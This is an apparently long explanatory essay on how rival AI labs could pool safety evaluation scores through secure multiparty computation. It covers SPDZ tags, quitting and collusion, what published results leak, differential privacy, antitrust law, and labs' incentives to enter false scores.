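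Majority voting gave no such warning in the same test. Two of the graders missed about nine in ten of the faulty solutions and outvoted the third, which caught 89 per cent of them. By NTQR's counts, the majority was right on 83 of the 281 solutions, while the third grader alone was right on 232. The graders' errors were nearly uncorrelated, so a majority can be wrong this often even without shared blind spots or collusion.

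A small set of transcripts with trusted labels would have exposed the two weak graders. Hossain and colleagues recommend using such a set to measure accuracy and find mistakes the graders have in common, and this is probably the best option for labs too. Human experts whom all four labs accept could label a few hundred transcripts and mix them with others, so that no lab knows which ones to grade with special care. The labs would enter their grades as shares, and the servers would check each grader against the hidden labels and leave out any that fell below an agreed standard. After that, complicated weights may add little. When Hossain and colleagues used trusted examples to choose a voting rule for eight sets of factual claims, they chose a plain majority every time.

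## When a participant breaks the protocol or quits

To get the mean, each server publishes its column total, and the totals of 161, 202, 840 and 157 add up to 360 modulo 1,000. If server A adds 40 to its total and publishes 201, the sum becomes 400 and the announced mean rises from 90 to 100. The other servers cannot detect the change from the protocol, because any number from 0 to 999 is an equally plausible total.

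The labs themselves would notice in this case, since the mean can be 100 only if all four measured 100. A more careful cheat would add 20, making the mean 95. That matches A's claim, and no lab can rule it out from its own score. Comparisons are just as easy to corrupt. The hidden answer to a comparison is a bit, so a server can reverse it by adding 1 to its share, without knowing what the answer was.

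Adding scores incorrectly is different from entering a false score. The imaginary official would also accept a false score but would add the scores correctly, so a protocol secure against active adversaries has to catch a server that doesn't.

### Tags under a key that nobody holds

The usual remedy gives every secret number an authentication tag, a second secret number that no longer matches if anyone alters the first. This method comes from SPDZ, a protocol named after its inventors' initials, which Damgård, Pastro and colleagues published in 2012 in *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*.

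Each server picks a random number and keeps it to itself. The sum of these numbers is the key *α*, which nobody knows. The tag of a secret *x* is

*γ* = *αx* mod *p*

where *p* is a prime modulus, and the servers hold the tag in shares too. Since *αx* + *αy* = *α*(*x* + *y*), they can add tags just as they add scores, without exchanging messages.

Nobody knows the key *α*, so lab A can't compute the tag for its own score *x*. The servers prepare a random number *r* that already has a tag, and reveal *r* only to A. A publishes *x* − *r*, and the servers add it to their sharing of *r* and add *α*(*x* − *r*) to the tag. A false score would also get a valid tag this way.

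When the servers open a sum *y*, server *i* uses its shares of the tag and the key to compute a check value:

*z*<sub>i</sub> = *γ*<sub>i</sub> − *α*<sub>i</sub>*y* mod *p*

For the labs' sum, with a modulus of 1,009 and a key of 577, the check values add up to *γ* − *αy*, which is 0 if *y* is correct.

| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Server D | Sum mod 1,009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the key | 214 | 903 | 78 | 391 | 577 |
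| Share of the scores' sum | 161 | 202 | 840 | 166 | 360 |
| Share of the tag | 530 | 47 | 812 | 495 | 875 |
| Check value if *y* = 360 | 174 | 874 | 984 | 995 | 0 |
| Check value if *y* = 380 | 939 | 976 | 433 | 238 | 568 |

If A adds 20 to its share, the check values add up to 568. To bring the total back to 0, A would have to add 20 × 577, which is 441 modulo 1,009, to its own check value. A can't work out this correction because it can't infer anything about the whole key from its share. All 1,009 possible corrections are equally likely, so the chance that a forgery passes is 1/*p*. With a 64-bit prime, that is less than one in nine billion billion.

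The servers must commit to their check values before revealing any of them. A commitment is a cryptographic record that fixes a value now and lets its owner reveal it later. Without commitments, A could wait for the other three values and then announce 371, which would make the total 0.

The modulus has to be prime. With the old modulus of 1,000, the multiples of 40 take only 25 different values, so adding 40 would pass the check one time in 25, and adding 500 would pass half the time. The modulus that suits processors best, 2<sup>64</sup>, has the same problem. Later versions of SPDZ fix this by computing modulo a larger power of two than the data needs.

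### Wrong triples with valid tags

Multiplication needs a further check. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) points out that a valid tag does not make a Beaver triple correct. If a server cheats during preparation so that *c* is *ab* + 5, every product computed from that triple is off by 5 and still has a valid tag.

SPDZ therefore uses up a second triple (*f*, *g*, *h*) to test the first. Once both are fixed, the servers draw a random public number *t*, open *ρ* = *ta* − *f* and *σ* = *b* − *g*, and check that

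*tc* − *h* − *σf* − *ρg* − *σρ* = 0

If the first triple is off by *Δ* and the second by *Δ*′, the left side equals *tΔ* − *Δ*′. A cheater would have to guess *t* in advance to make this 0. After the check, the servers discard the second triple.

To save time, the participants check all the previously opened values together just before opening the result. They combine the checks into one, using random weights so that nobody can arrange for errors to cancel out. If this check fails, they stop without opening the result.

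### One honest lab or an honest majority

SPDZ detects tampering even if three of the four labs conspire against the fourth. Other protocols require an honest majority, which with four servers means at most one can be corrupt, but they can repair the damage as well as detect it.

Suppose the labs use Shamir's scheme with a threshold of two. The four servers' shares of the sum then lie on a straight line, such as 360 + 120*z*, whose value at *z* = 0 is the sum. The servers hold 480, 600, 720 and 840. If the first server publishes 560 instead, the other three points still lie on one line, and no other line passes through more than two of the published points, so everyone can see which share is false and still recover the sum of 360. With a threshold of three, the labs would notice an error but could not tell which server made it.

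The drawback is that any two labs can reconstruct every score. Two rivals could easily collude, so four labs running their own servers would do better with a protocol like SPDZ.

Active security takes more time, and how much more depends on whether the timing includes preparation. According to *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (2024), SPDZ doubles the work of each operation because the servers update a tag along with every value. Preparation adds far more. In three-party tests by Damgård and colleagues, a 64-bit multiplication took 0.05 milliseconds, and preparing it took about 13 milliseconds.

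Filienko and colleagues timed whole computations on genetic data, using three servers with an honest majority. Protection against an active adversary made the runs 37 to 70 times as long, and the largest job went from seven minutes to almost six hours. All three servers ran on one machine, so these figures include no real network delay.

The labs' nine comparisons take about 1.7 seconds on a slow network, excluding preparation. Even 70 times that is only two minutes, so the labs have little reason to settle for passive security. They could also measure the slowdown before deciding. Keller's *MP-SPDZ* describes a toolkit that runs the same program under 30 protocol variants, which cover all the common assumptions about adversaries.

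### Quitting after seeing the result

Tags can't force a server to send anything. Suppose B, C and D have published their column totals of 202, 840 and 157, and A has not. Server A adds its own 161, sees that the mean is 90, and reports a network fault instead of publishing its total. The others can't compute the mean from the three random numbers they have. If the servers had committed to their totals beforehand, A could not change its total, but it could still refuse to reveal it.

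Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol can prevent this in general without an honest majority. His proof concerns two parties who toss a coin by exchanging messages. At some point one of them knows more about the outcome than the other and can bias the coin by quitting then. Adding rounds makes the bias smaller but never removes it. The labs' sum has the same problem, because labs that could compute sums with complete fairness could also toss a fair coin by entering random numbers and checking whether the total is odd.

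Cryptographers have since found completely fair protocols for some functions, including the millionaires' comparison over a small range. For other functions, the parties can reveal the result one binary digit at a time so a quitter is never more than one digit ahead, but this doesn't help if the result is a single yes or no.

If a lab quits only when the result is bad for it, the public sees only the good results. METR's pilot let labs withdraw silently, which created the same risk.

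Halpern and Teague (2004) showed that self-interested parties may withhold their shares even if none of them wants to sabotage the computation. They assume that each party wants to learn the secret and, as a second preference, wants the others not to learn it. What a lab learns depends only on the shares that the others send, and sending its own share can only help them, so it never loses by withholding it. If every lab reasons this way, nobody sends anything.

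They hide which round reveals the real result. Most rounds are dummies, and if anyone withholds a share in a dummy round, the others stop for good and nobody learns the result. Suppose a lab values learning the result together with the others at 1, learning it alone at 3, and nobody learning it at 0. If each round has a probability *β* of being the real one, withholding a share is worth 3*β* on average, which is better than the 1 from cooperating only if *β* is more than a third.

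The threat to stop works only on labs that want to know the result. Lab A has a public claim of 95 to protect and might prefer that nobody find out, so the threat would not deter it.

### Naming, fining or bypassing the quitter

Some protocols offer identifiable abort, which De Viti and colleagues describe as exposing at least one cheater whenever a computation fails. The original SPDZ doesn't offer this, so a check total of 568 shows that somebody cheated but not who. Damgård and colleagues did not know how to identify the cheater without making the protocol less efficient.

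A lab that stops responding is easier to identify than one that tampers. If the labs announce each run in advance and post their totals on a public board by a deadline, everyone can see whose total is missing. They can't tell whether that lab quit or its server crashed, but after a crash the lab can post the same total the next day. If it still refuses, people would probably conclude that it quit deliberately.

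The labs could also pay deposits that they forfeit if they don't open their commitments in time. To deter a lab, the deposit has to exceed what the lab would gain by suppressing the result, which could be a very large sum shortly before a major product launch.

A simpler option is to have an outside body announce the result. Each server sends its column total and check value over an encrypted channel to this body, which does the final addition. Lab A can still refuse to send its total, but it has to decide before it knows the result. The labs need to trust the outside body not to reveal the result to anyone early, but they don't need to trust it with their scores, because it sees only four random numbers and the sum it is about to publish.

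If outside servers run the whole computation, the labs cannot quit after submitting their shares. With an honest majority and some redundancy, the computation can finish even if one server fails. But the secrecy of the scores then depends on the operators not colluding.

### Who can be trusted not to collude

The protocol can't detect two servers secretly comparing their shares, and tags don't help because the servers haven't altered anything. Filienko and colleagues assume that their servers don't collude. Li and Zhang (2026) designed a two-server system for private medical diagnosis in *Silent Guardians*. They suggest running it on independent clouds such as AWS and Azure, which they think makes collusion unlikely. Their tag check protects against one malicious server, and they leave collusion to future work.

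That assumption is reasonable for a hospital but more doubtful for AI labs, because AWS belongs to Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and Azure belongs to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft have good reason to keep secrets from each other, but both might like to know a third lab's score.

The same is true of servers that the labs run themselves. B, C and D compete with one another, but all three might gain from seeing A's number. Additive sharing at least requires all three to collude to recover it, and each of them could later expose the other two.

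If a government can order every operator in its territory to hand over shares, three companies there protect the shares from that government no better than one would. Operators in two allied countries may not be independent either. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of a new weakness in encryption from its American partner through classified channels. If the agencies exchange secrets of that kind, labs can't safely assume that the agencies wouldn't exchange shares too.

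Labs can make collusion harder by choosing operators with different owners in unconnected countries and having them delete all shares after each run. With additive sharing, a lab that still distrusts the operators can keep its score secret by running one of the servers itself.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The proof that an incomplete set of shares reveals nothing doesn't depend on any unsolved mathematical problem, so no advance in codebreaking can overturn it, but other parts of the system do depend on such problems.

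On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography that the internet relies on. They did not name the algorithms, but said the findings don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. It is unclear whether the affected systems are weaker or completely broken (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). The NSA and two other US agencies had judged a few days earlier that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

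The consequences for MPC depend on which part fails, and when.

| Part of the system | What protects it | If someone breaks it years later |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Randomness alone | Nothing to break |
| Tag check | A secret random key | Too late to forge anything |
| Private channels | Encryption | Recorded messages reveal the shares, and so the scores |
| Proof of who sent a message | Digital signatures | Too late to impersonate a server |
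| Triple generation | Homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer | Recorded messages may reveal *a*, and so the scores |

The most obvious concern is the channels between servers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites. MPC servers often protect their messages with the same methods. An eavesdropper could record the traffic now and decrypt it later, although a refusal rate from 2026 will probably matter little by then.

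A separate discovery is more relevant to triples, which SPDZ prepares using encryption based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). In November 2026, Anthropic shared with cryptographers a new attack on some lattice problems with extra algebraic structure, a family that includes the kind SPDZ relies on. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, concluded that the attack needs a large quantum computer and is far from practical against current standards. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers. CIRG expects others to improve the new attack soon. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its standards and urges organisations to adopt them faster.

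Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already reported two such results in July, neither of which affected systems in use. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other was an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data.

The labs can't get SPDZ's level of protection without cryptographic assumptions because, as Damgård and colleagues note, unconditionally secure protocols cannot exist when most participants may be corrupt. The exception is when the labs compute only a sum and need protection only against a passive adversary. Sharing four scores takes only 12 private messages of eight bytes each, so the labs could encrypt them with one-time pads delivered by courier, and no mathematical discovery would expose the scores. For everything else, CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different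 kinds of mathematics and designing systems so that users can quickly replace any one scheme.

Labs have another reason to follow that advice. If Anthropic and OpenAI took part in a joint computation, they would know, unlike the other labs, which widely used algorithms are weak. Both companies say they have restricted access to the findings, but their competitors would be wise to choose encryption that doesn't depend on those restrictions.

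## What the published result gives away

If every server follows the protocol and the encryption holds, MPC hides everything except the result, but with only four labs the result reveals a lot. Four scores with a mean of 90 add up to 360, so Lab B can subtract its own 91 and learn that the other three add up to 269. Since no score can exceed 100, each of those three must be at least 69. If B, C and D share their scores, they can subtract their combined 263 from 360 and get A's 97 exactly. With only two labs, each could calculate the other's exact score from the mean and its own score.

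Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured this leakage for average salaries. Their adversary controls some participants and wants the input of a target, and they call everyone else a spectator. The adversary can always subtract its own inputs, so only the spectators protect the target. If all inputs follow the same normal distribution and there are *n* spectators, the published average reduces the uncertainty about the target by

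½ log<sub>2</sub>((*n* + 1) / *n*) bits

When B wants A's score, C and D are spectators, and the loss is 0.29 bits, which reduces the standard deviation of B's estimate by 18 per cent. If C helps B, the reduction is 29 per cent, and if D helps too, B learns A's score exactly. For salaries, five spectators keep the loss below 5 per cent of the initial uncertainty, and 24 keep it below 1 per cent.

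Labs would probably give away more than these averages suggest. Baccarini and colleagues also found that a result reveals more about inputs near the ends of the range, and refusal rates tend to be near the top. If the mean were 99 and B had scored 99, B would know that no other lab scored below 97.

### Mean, median, count or a single answer

Before the computation, B knows only that each of the other three labs has a whole-number score from 0 to 100, which allows 1,030,301 combinations. The table shows how many of these B can't rule out after each kind of result, and what B, C and D can learn about A by colluding.

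| Published result | Combinations left for B | What B, C and D learn about A's score |
|---|---|---|
| The mean is 90 | 528 | It is exactly 97 |
| The median is 90.5 | 5,430 | It is at least 91 |
| One lab reached 95 | 162,450 | It is at least 95 |
| The mean is below 95 | 1,029,937 | Nothing |

Many of these combinations were never plausible, so the numbers are only a rough guide. A yes-or-no answer reveals little only if everyone expected it. If the mean had reached 95, B would have had only 364 combinations left.

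The figures for the median assume that the servers keep the result of every comparison secret-shared. If an adversary can read all the messages, finding a median also reveals who holds it and who is above or below it, according to *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private* (2026).

Publishing several statistics is much riskier than publishing one. Suppose the labs announce the mean of 90 and the standard deviation of 5.3. B can work out that the other three scores' differences from the mean add up to −1 and that the squares of those differences add up to 113. Only two sets of whole-number scores fit: 97, 90 and 82, or 94, 94 and 81. If the labs also announce that one of them reached 95, B can rule out the second set and knows every score. Since A has publicly claimed at least 95, B can easily guess that the 97 is A's. If scores were in tenths, more sets would fit, but publishing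 the median too would leave only two nearly identical sets: 97, 90 and 82, or 96.9, 90 and 82.1.

The labs therefore need to agree on the full list of outputs in advance and check what the outputs reveal in combination. Instead of the standard deviation, they could publish only whether the range exceeds 10 points, which still warns readers when the test results differ widely.

They could also make the result less precise. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (Ah-Fat and Huth, 2018) proposes replacing a revealing function with an approximate one, chosen to best balance accuracy and privacy. A simple version is to round the mean to the nearest five. B, C and D would then learn only that A scored at least 87. But a mean of 93 would be published as 95 and appear to confirm A's claim.

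### When a lab joins or leaves

Suppose lab E joins the next round, the other four enter the same scores as before, and the new mean is 88. Five scores with a mean of 88 add up to 440. Anyone who knows the earlier total of 360, even someone who took part in neither round, can subtract it and find that E scored 80.

The same happens when a lab leaves. If D drops out, the remaining scores have a mean of 92.7 and a total of 278. Subtracting that from the previous total gives D's score, 82. The new round reveals this score even though D took no part in it and might have left to avoid exposure.

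Baccarini and colleagues found that leakage from two rounds is lowest when about half of the spectators are new. With ten spectators, the second round then adds 31 per cent to what the first revealed. If six of the ten stay and the target takes part only once, the second round adds 52 per cent. Labs can't replace half the group each time, because so few companies build the most capable models.

Fresh tests give only limited protection. If A, B and C each rerun the test on the same version of the model with 1,000 new prompts, their scores will change a little by chance, but an outsider could still estimate D's score from the two totals, with a standard error of about two points. It would be safer to change the membership only when a new version of the model comes out, and to let several labs join or leave at once. If two leave together, outsiders learn only the sum of their scores, but each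 of the two can work out the other's.

Labs could make the same mistake within a single round by publishing the average of all four scores next to the average without A. Together, the two averages would reveal A's score. Readers might reasonably want the average without A, since A is the company whose claim is under test.

### Differential privacy with four labs

Differential privacy means adding calibrated noise to a result so that it barely depends on any single input. The definition, as Yang and colleagues give it, compares two sets of inputs, *X* and *X*′, that differ in one participant's entry. A randomised procedure *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

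Pr[*M*(*X*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> Pr[*M*(*X*′) ∈ *S*]

Smaller values of the privacy parameter *ε* give more privacy. When *ε* is 1, changing D's score from 82 to anything else makes any result at most 2.7 times as likely. This holds even if the other three labs pool everything they know.

The standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise is the largest change one input can make to the result, divided by *ε*. One lab's score can range from 0 to 100, so it can move the mean of four scores by up to 25 points. With *ε* at 1, the noise has a scale of 25 and a standard deviation of 25√2, or about 35 points. That is more than twice the 15-point gap between the labs' lowest score, 82, and their highest, 97.

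With this much noise, the published mean would wrongly reach 95 about 41 per cent of the time. In about a third of cases it would be below 0 or above 100, which is impossible for a refusal rate.

The labs could reduce the noise by agreeing to count any score below 80 as 80. The standard deviation would fall to seven points, and the mean would wrongly reach 95 only 18 per cent of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to one point would take 29 labs with this rule, or 142 without it. Four labs could instead raise *ε* to 35, but a change in one lab's score could then make a result more than a quadrillion times as likely, so the guarantee would offer no meaningful protection.

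Other outputs have the same problem. With four labs, the noise on a count has a standard deviation of 1.4. To protect a single yes-or-no answer, the servers would have to publish the wrong answer 27 per cent of the time. Repeated rounds also weaken the guarantee, because their privacy parameters add up. After four rounds at *ε* = 1, the factor of 2.7 grows to 55.

MPC does reduce the noise needed. Without a trusted party or MPC, each lab would have to add noise to its own score, and the noise in the mean would have a standard deviation of 71 points instead of 35. With MPC, the servers can add noise once, to the total. IETF's *Binomial DP in MPC* (2024), a draft technical standard, describes how each server can contribute part of the noise, based on how many servers it expects to be honest. No server should know the total noise, because it could then subtract that noise from the published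 result.

The developers of SCRAM, an MIT system that lets firms pool figures on cyberattacks, also had to protect small groups. In *Beyond Cryptography*, Pence (2022) studied SCRAM's counts and proposed deniable privacy as an alternative to differential privacy, because the system had few contributors and its users could tolerate little noise.

A later MIT thesis from 2024, by Magrefty, in *Advancing SCRAM*, showed that the system's totals revealed sensitive information about individual firms. Magrefty used a linear program, a method that finds the highest or lowest value consistent with a set of linear conditions. For the labs, it would find B's lower limit of 69 for A's score. He found existing privacy methods inadequate for small data sets and proposed two new ones:

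- Integer-binary randomised response turns a whole number into yes-or-no questions, which each participant sometimes answers falsely at random.
- Clustering-based output perturbation groups similar values and publishes summary statistics for each group.

Magrefty concludes that these methods balance privacy and usefulness, but four labs are probably too few for either. Suppose each lab answers the question "Is your score at least 95?" truthfully 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to *ε* = 1. The estimate of how many of the four labs reached 95 would have a standard deviation of 1.9. Grouping similar scores and publishing each group's average would leave D in a group of its own and reveal its score of 82. If the labs required groups of two, the averages would be 94 and 86, and B could tell from its own 91 that it was in the higher group and that the other member had scored 97.

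Four labs would do better to limit what they publish than to add noise to it. A truthful answer to one well-chosen question reveals little to competitors and is more useful to the public than a noisy mean that could be off by 35 points.

### Holding a lab to account

Hiding individual scores makes it harder to act on a bad result. If the labs publish only the mean of 90, nobody can ask A or D to explain its score. A can tell its customers that a rival must have made a mistake, or blame the noise if the labs added any.

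One compromise is to name a lab and reveal its score only if the score crosses a threshold the labs agreed on beforehand, such as being more than eight points from the median. For each lab, the servers compare the squared distance from the median with 64, which produces a hidden 1 if the distance is larger and a hidden 0 otherwise. They multiply this hidden value by the lab's score and publish the product, which is 0 for A, B and C and 82 for D. This takes only a few extra multiplications and comparisons, but the zeros reveal that A, B and C scored within eight points of the median.

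This rule identifies the lab that disagrees most, which isn't necessarily the one that is wrong. A threshold of six points would identify both A and D. If a score crosses the threshold, the transcripts should therefore be examined, and the servers could send the score to an outside assessor instead of publishing it.

It seems fairer to put the burden on the company that made the claim. A could agree in advance that if at least three of the four labs measure below 95, it will show its own score and transcripts to an assessor. The other labs would stay anonymous, and A could hardly object to someone checking a claim it chose to make in public. If A's score became public too, the labs would have to leave out the mean, because B could subtract A's 97 and its own 91 from the total of 360 and learn that C's and D's scores add up to 172.

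### Information exchange under competition law

Competition law limits what rivals may tell one another, because companies that know each other's prices, costs and plans can more easily avoid competing. MPC can reduce the legal risk by reducing what the labs learn, but not if they can work out one another's figures from the result.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation (agreements between competitors), aggregated data is less risky if companies can't easily trace it to one company. Four labs that publish a mean might have trouble meeting that condition. Under the same guidelines, exchanging information about future product characteristics that matter to consumers may be illegal whatever its actual effects, so a pooled score for an unreleased model is riskier than one for a model already on sale.

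The United States used to have a numerical rule. Under a 1996 policy statement on health care, the authorities would normally not challenge a survey of prices or wages if it met these conditions:

- a third party managed the survey;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five providers contributed to each statistic;
- no provider accounted for more than 25 per cent of a statistic by weight;
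- nobody could identify an individual provider's figures from the results.

Companies in other industries also relied on these conditions. The four labs would fail the third condition, and the mean would fail the last if three of the labs colluded. An equal-weighted mean would just meet the 25 per cent limit, but a mean weighted by the number of prompts would exceed it if A ran more than half of the prompts. A protocol that the labs run themselves also has no third party.

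The Justice Department withdrew the statement in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed that July. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. According to the American Action Forum, the agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not address technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, as Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026) reported.

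Uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages labs from cooperating. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 Just Security article by two supporters of new legislation, gives the example of distillation. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which several large labs share safety information, had cautiously discussed how to detect distillation but had not discussed how to counter it, for legal reasons.

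U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill in July 2026 to reduce this uncertainty. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about certain AI security risks in good faith and only to evaluate or reduce those risks. The risks include AI that substantially helps someone develop biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, and AI that humans can no longer effectively oversee. The companies would have to prove they met the conditions. Each recipient would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information, and the exemption would not cover price or cost information.

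The bill would probably cover a pooled refusal rate if all the prompts were about such weapons. It would be less likely to cover a score that also included requests for, say, defamatory articles, because it allows only an insubstantial part of the exchange to serve another purpose. MPC could be one of the required internal controls because it keeps a lab from receiving scores that it could misuse.

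Much of the opposition concerns another part of the bill, which would let labs coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI if they notified the Justice Department first. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' campaign for an exemption a ruse. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on development limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. These criticisms apply only weakly to pooling test results, which restricts competition much less than agreeing to delay a product. They would apply fully if the labs also agreed not to release any model with a pooled score below 95.

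Labs may not need a new law just to pool scores. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November 2026, most experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI. Several favoured guidance such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan.

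Just Security objects that these letters often take months and that agency guidance does not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. The delay matters when labs must respond to an urgent threat, but much less for a test they plan to repeat every year. Four labs could ask for a letter before they enter any scores, and describe the exact function, the membership rules and every planned output in their request. They would have a stronger case if they released only a yes-or-no answer, to everyone at the same time.

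## Why a competing lab might enter false results

An MPC protocol, like the imaginary official, computes correctly on whatever the labs enter. If D measured 82 and enters 0, the servers will publish a mean of 69.5, and every check in the protocol will pass. Kantarcioglu and Jiang (2013) explain in *Incentive Compatible Privacy-preserving Data Analysis* that techniques that reveal only the final result can't verify whether the parties were truthful about their private data.

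Secrecy also makes a lie harder to notice. When OpenAI published its tests of Claude in 2025, Anthropic could read the examples and dispute them. If D enters 0 in a pooled computation, the other labs can't see that entry, so they can't dispute it.

### Who gains from which number

Lab A has publicly claimed 95 per cent, so it gains from a high score. B, C and D compete with A for customers and gain if A's model looks unsafe. Three labs therefore have a motive to lower the score, and only A has a motive to raise it.

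If each lab tests its own model and the labs publish an industry average, every lab has a motive to exaggerate its results and none to contradict the others, because a high average might persuade legislators that new rules are unnecessary.

Labs also have reasons to be honest. A serious accident with any lab's model could bring distrust and regulation for all of them. A would want to know about a weakness before an attacker finds it, and B's safety staff would want to know whether A's methods are worth copying. B might also be restrained by the fear that A will mark down B's model in the next round, but MPC hides who lied, so A would not know which lab to retaliate against.

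Lying also carries some legal risk. SB 53, a California law on the most capable AI models, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an exemption for good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, which would not cover a deliberate lie. However, a score may not count as a "statement" when the lab splits it into random shares that nobody reads, and a general refusal rate may not concern catastrophic risk.

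### What a false score can do

How much damage a lie does depends on the function the labs chose.

| Scores entered | Mean | Median | Labs at 95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest: 97, 91, 90, 82 | 90 | 90.5 | 1 |
| A enters 100 | 90.75 | 90.5 | 1 |
| D enters 0 | 69.5 | 90.5 | 1 |
| B enters 0 | 67.25 | 86 | 1 |
| C and D enter 0 | 47 | 45.5 | 1 |
| B, C and D enter 0 | 24.25 | 0 | 1 |

A's rivals can lower the mean by more than A can raise it. Honest refusal rates are close to 100, so A can overstate its rate by only three points, while each rival can understate its own by more than 80. A could not raise the mean to 95 even by reporting a perfect score.

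D's lie doesn't move the median because D already had the lowest score. B's lie does, because B's 91 was one of the two middle scores. But with one liar among four labs, the median always stays between the average of the two lowest honest scores and the average of the two highest. Two liars who agree on what to enter can break this protection by pushing one of the two middle scores as far as they like. With five labs, it would take three.

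The count doesn't change in any of these cases, because B, C and D were already below 95. In general, each lab that lies can change the count by at most one.

A crude lie also makes the scores vary suspiciously. If D enters 0, the standard deviation rises from 5.3 to 40 points, more than any honest disagreement would explain. The servers could also treat any score below 80 as 80, the same rule that reduced the noise needed for differential privacy. D's 0 would then reduce the mean only to 89.5, but a careful liar would enter about 80 anyway.

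### Misleading everyone but yourself

Suppose B measured 91 and enters 81. The labs see a mean of 87.5. B knows that it removed 10 points from the total, so it adds 2.5 and gets the true mean of 90, which nobody else has.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005) analysed this kind of lie in *Non-cooperative computation*. Each participant reports an input to a trusted centre, much like the imaginary official. As in Halpern and Teague's model, participants care most about learning the correct result and second about keeping it from the others. A function is non-cooperatively computable if nobody can do better by lying when everyone else reports truthfully and accepts the announced result.

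For functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, two defects make this impossible:

- The function is reversible if one participant's lie always flips the answer. An example is whether the number of yes votes is even. The liar flips the answer back and everyone else is wrong.
- The function is dominated if some input settles the answer by itself and the opposite input does not. A participant with that input already knows the answer, so it can lie without losing anything.

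A majority vote has neither defect, because a liar can't tell whether its vote made the difference.

The same test applies to the labs' outputs. The mean fails, and so does the count of labs that reach 95, because a lab that misreports its side of the threshold can correct the count by one. Shoham and Tennenholtz note that the highest and lowest scores fail but every rank in between passes, including the median when the number of labs is odd. The median of four passes as well. If B enters 81 and the published median is 86, B's lie may have lowered it by anything from 0 to 5 points, depending on scores that B can't see, so B can't work out the true median either.

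Asking only whether the mean reaches 95 almost works, but a lab that measured 79 already knows that the answer is no, because even perfect scores from the other three labs couldn't raise the mean to 95. It could therefore enter 100 without losing anything. Asking whether at least three of the four labs measured below 95 has neither defect.

This result is weaker than it looks because it assumes that labs mainly want to know the answer. McGrew, Porter and Shoham extended the theory to participants who also want to hide their own inputs and learn those of others, and analyzed all 24 rankings of the four goals in their model. Those goals don't include influencing what the public believes, which is probably the strongest motive here. A would willingly give up learning the exact median to get a published figure of 95.

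*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) gives a bleaker result for a more competitive model. Rivals send private estimates of the same quantity to a server that averages them. Each rival's reward is the others' average squared error minus a multiple of its own. A liar can subtract its own lie from the published average, so lying doesn't increase its own error, and a larger lie does more damage to the others. As long as the others give the average any weight, someone gains by lying more, so the game has no equilibrium in which all lies stay within limits. Labs reporting refusal rates, however, could only enter values between 0 and 100%.

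### Rival firms and figures nobody can check

Economists have asked since the 1980s whether competing firms would share private information about demand or costs. In the standard model, firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, so each firm wants its rivals to produce less.

Gal-Or (1985) found in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that when competing firms are uncertain about demand, the only equilibrium is for nobody to share information. But Kirby (1988) found in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms* that sharing can be an equilibrium and benefit every firm if costs rise steeply enough with output and firms share only with those that share in return. Labs can't easily copy that arrangement because a pooled safety result is meant to be published, so a lab that contributes nothing learns it too.

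Most of this research assumes that a firm can withhold a figure but not falsify it. Ziv (1993) dropped this assumption for two firms with private costs. *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) explains Ziv's result. If each firm believed the other's announcement, each would announce the lowest possible cost, whatever its real cost, to look aggressive and make its rival cut production. Truthful announcements therefore can't be an equilibrium, even though both firms would gain from an enforceable agreement to share cost information. Ziv doubted that a contract could solve the problem, because outsiders don't audit internal cost figures and an agreement to punish false reports might violate antitrust law.

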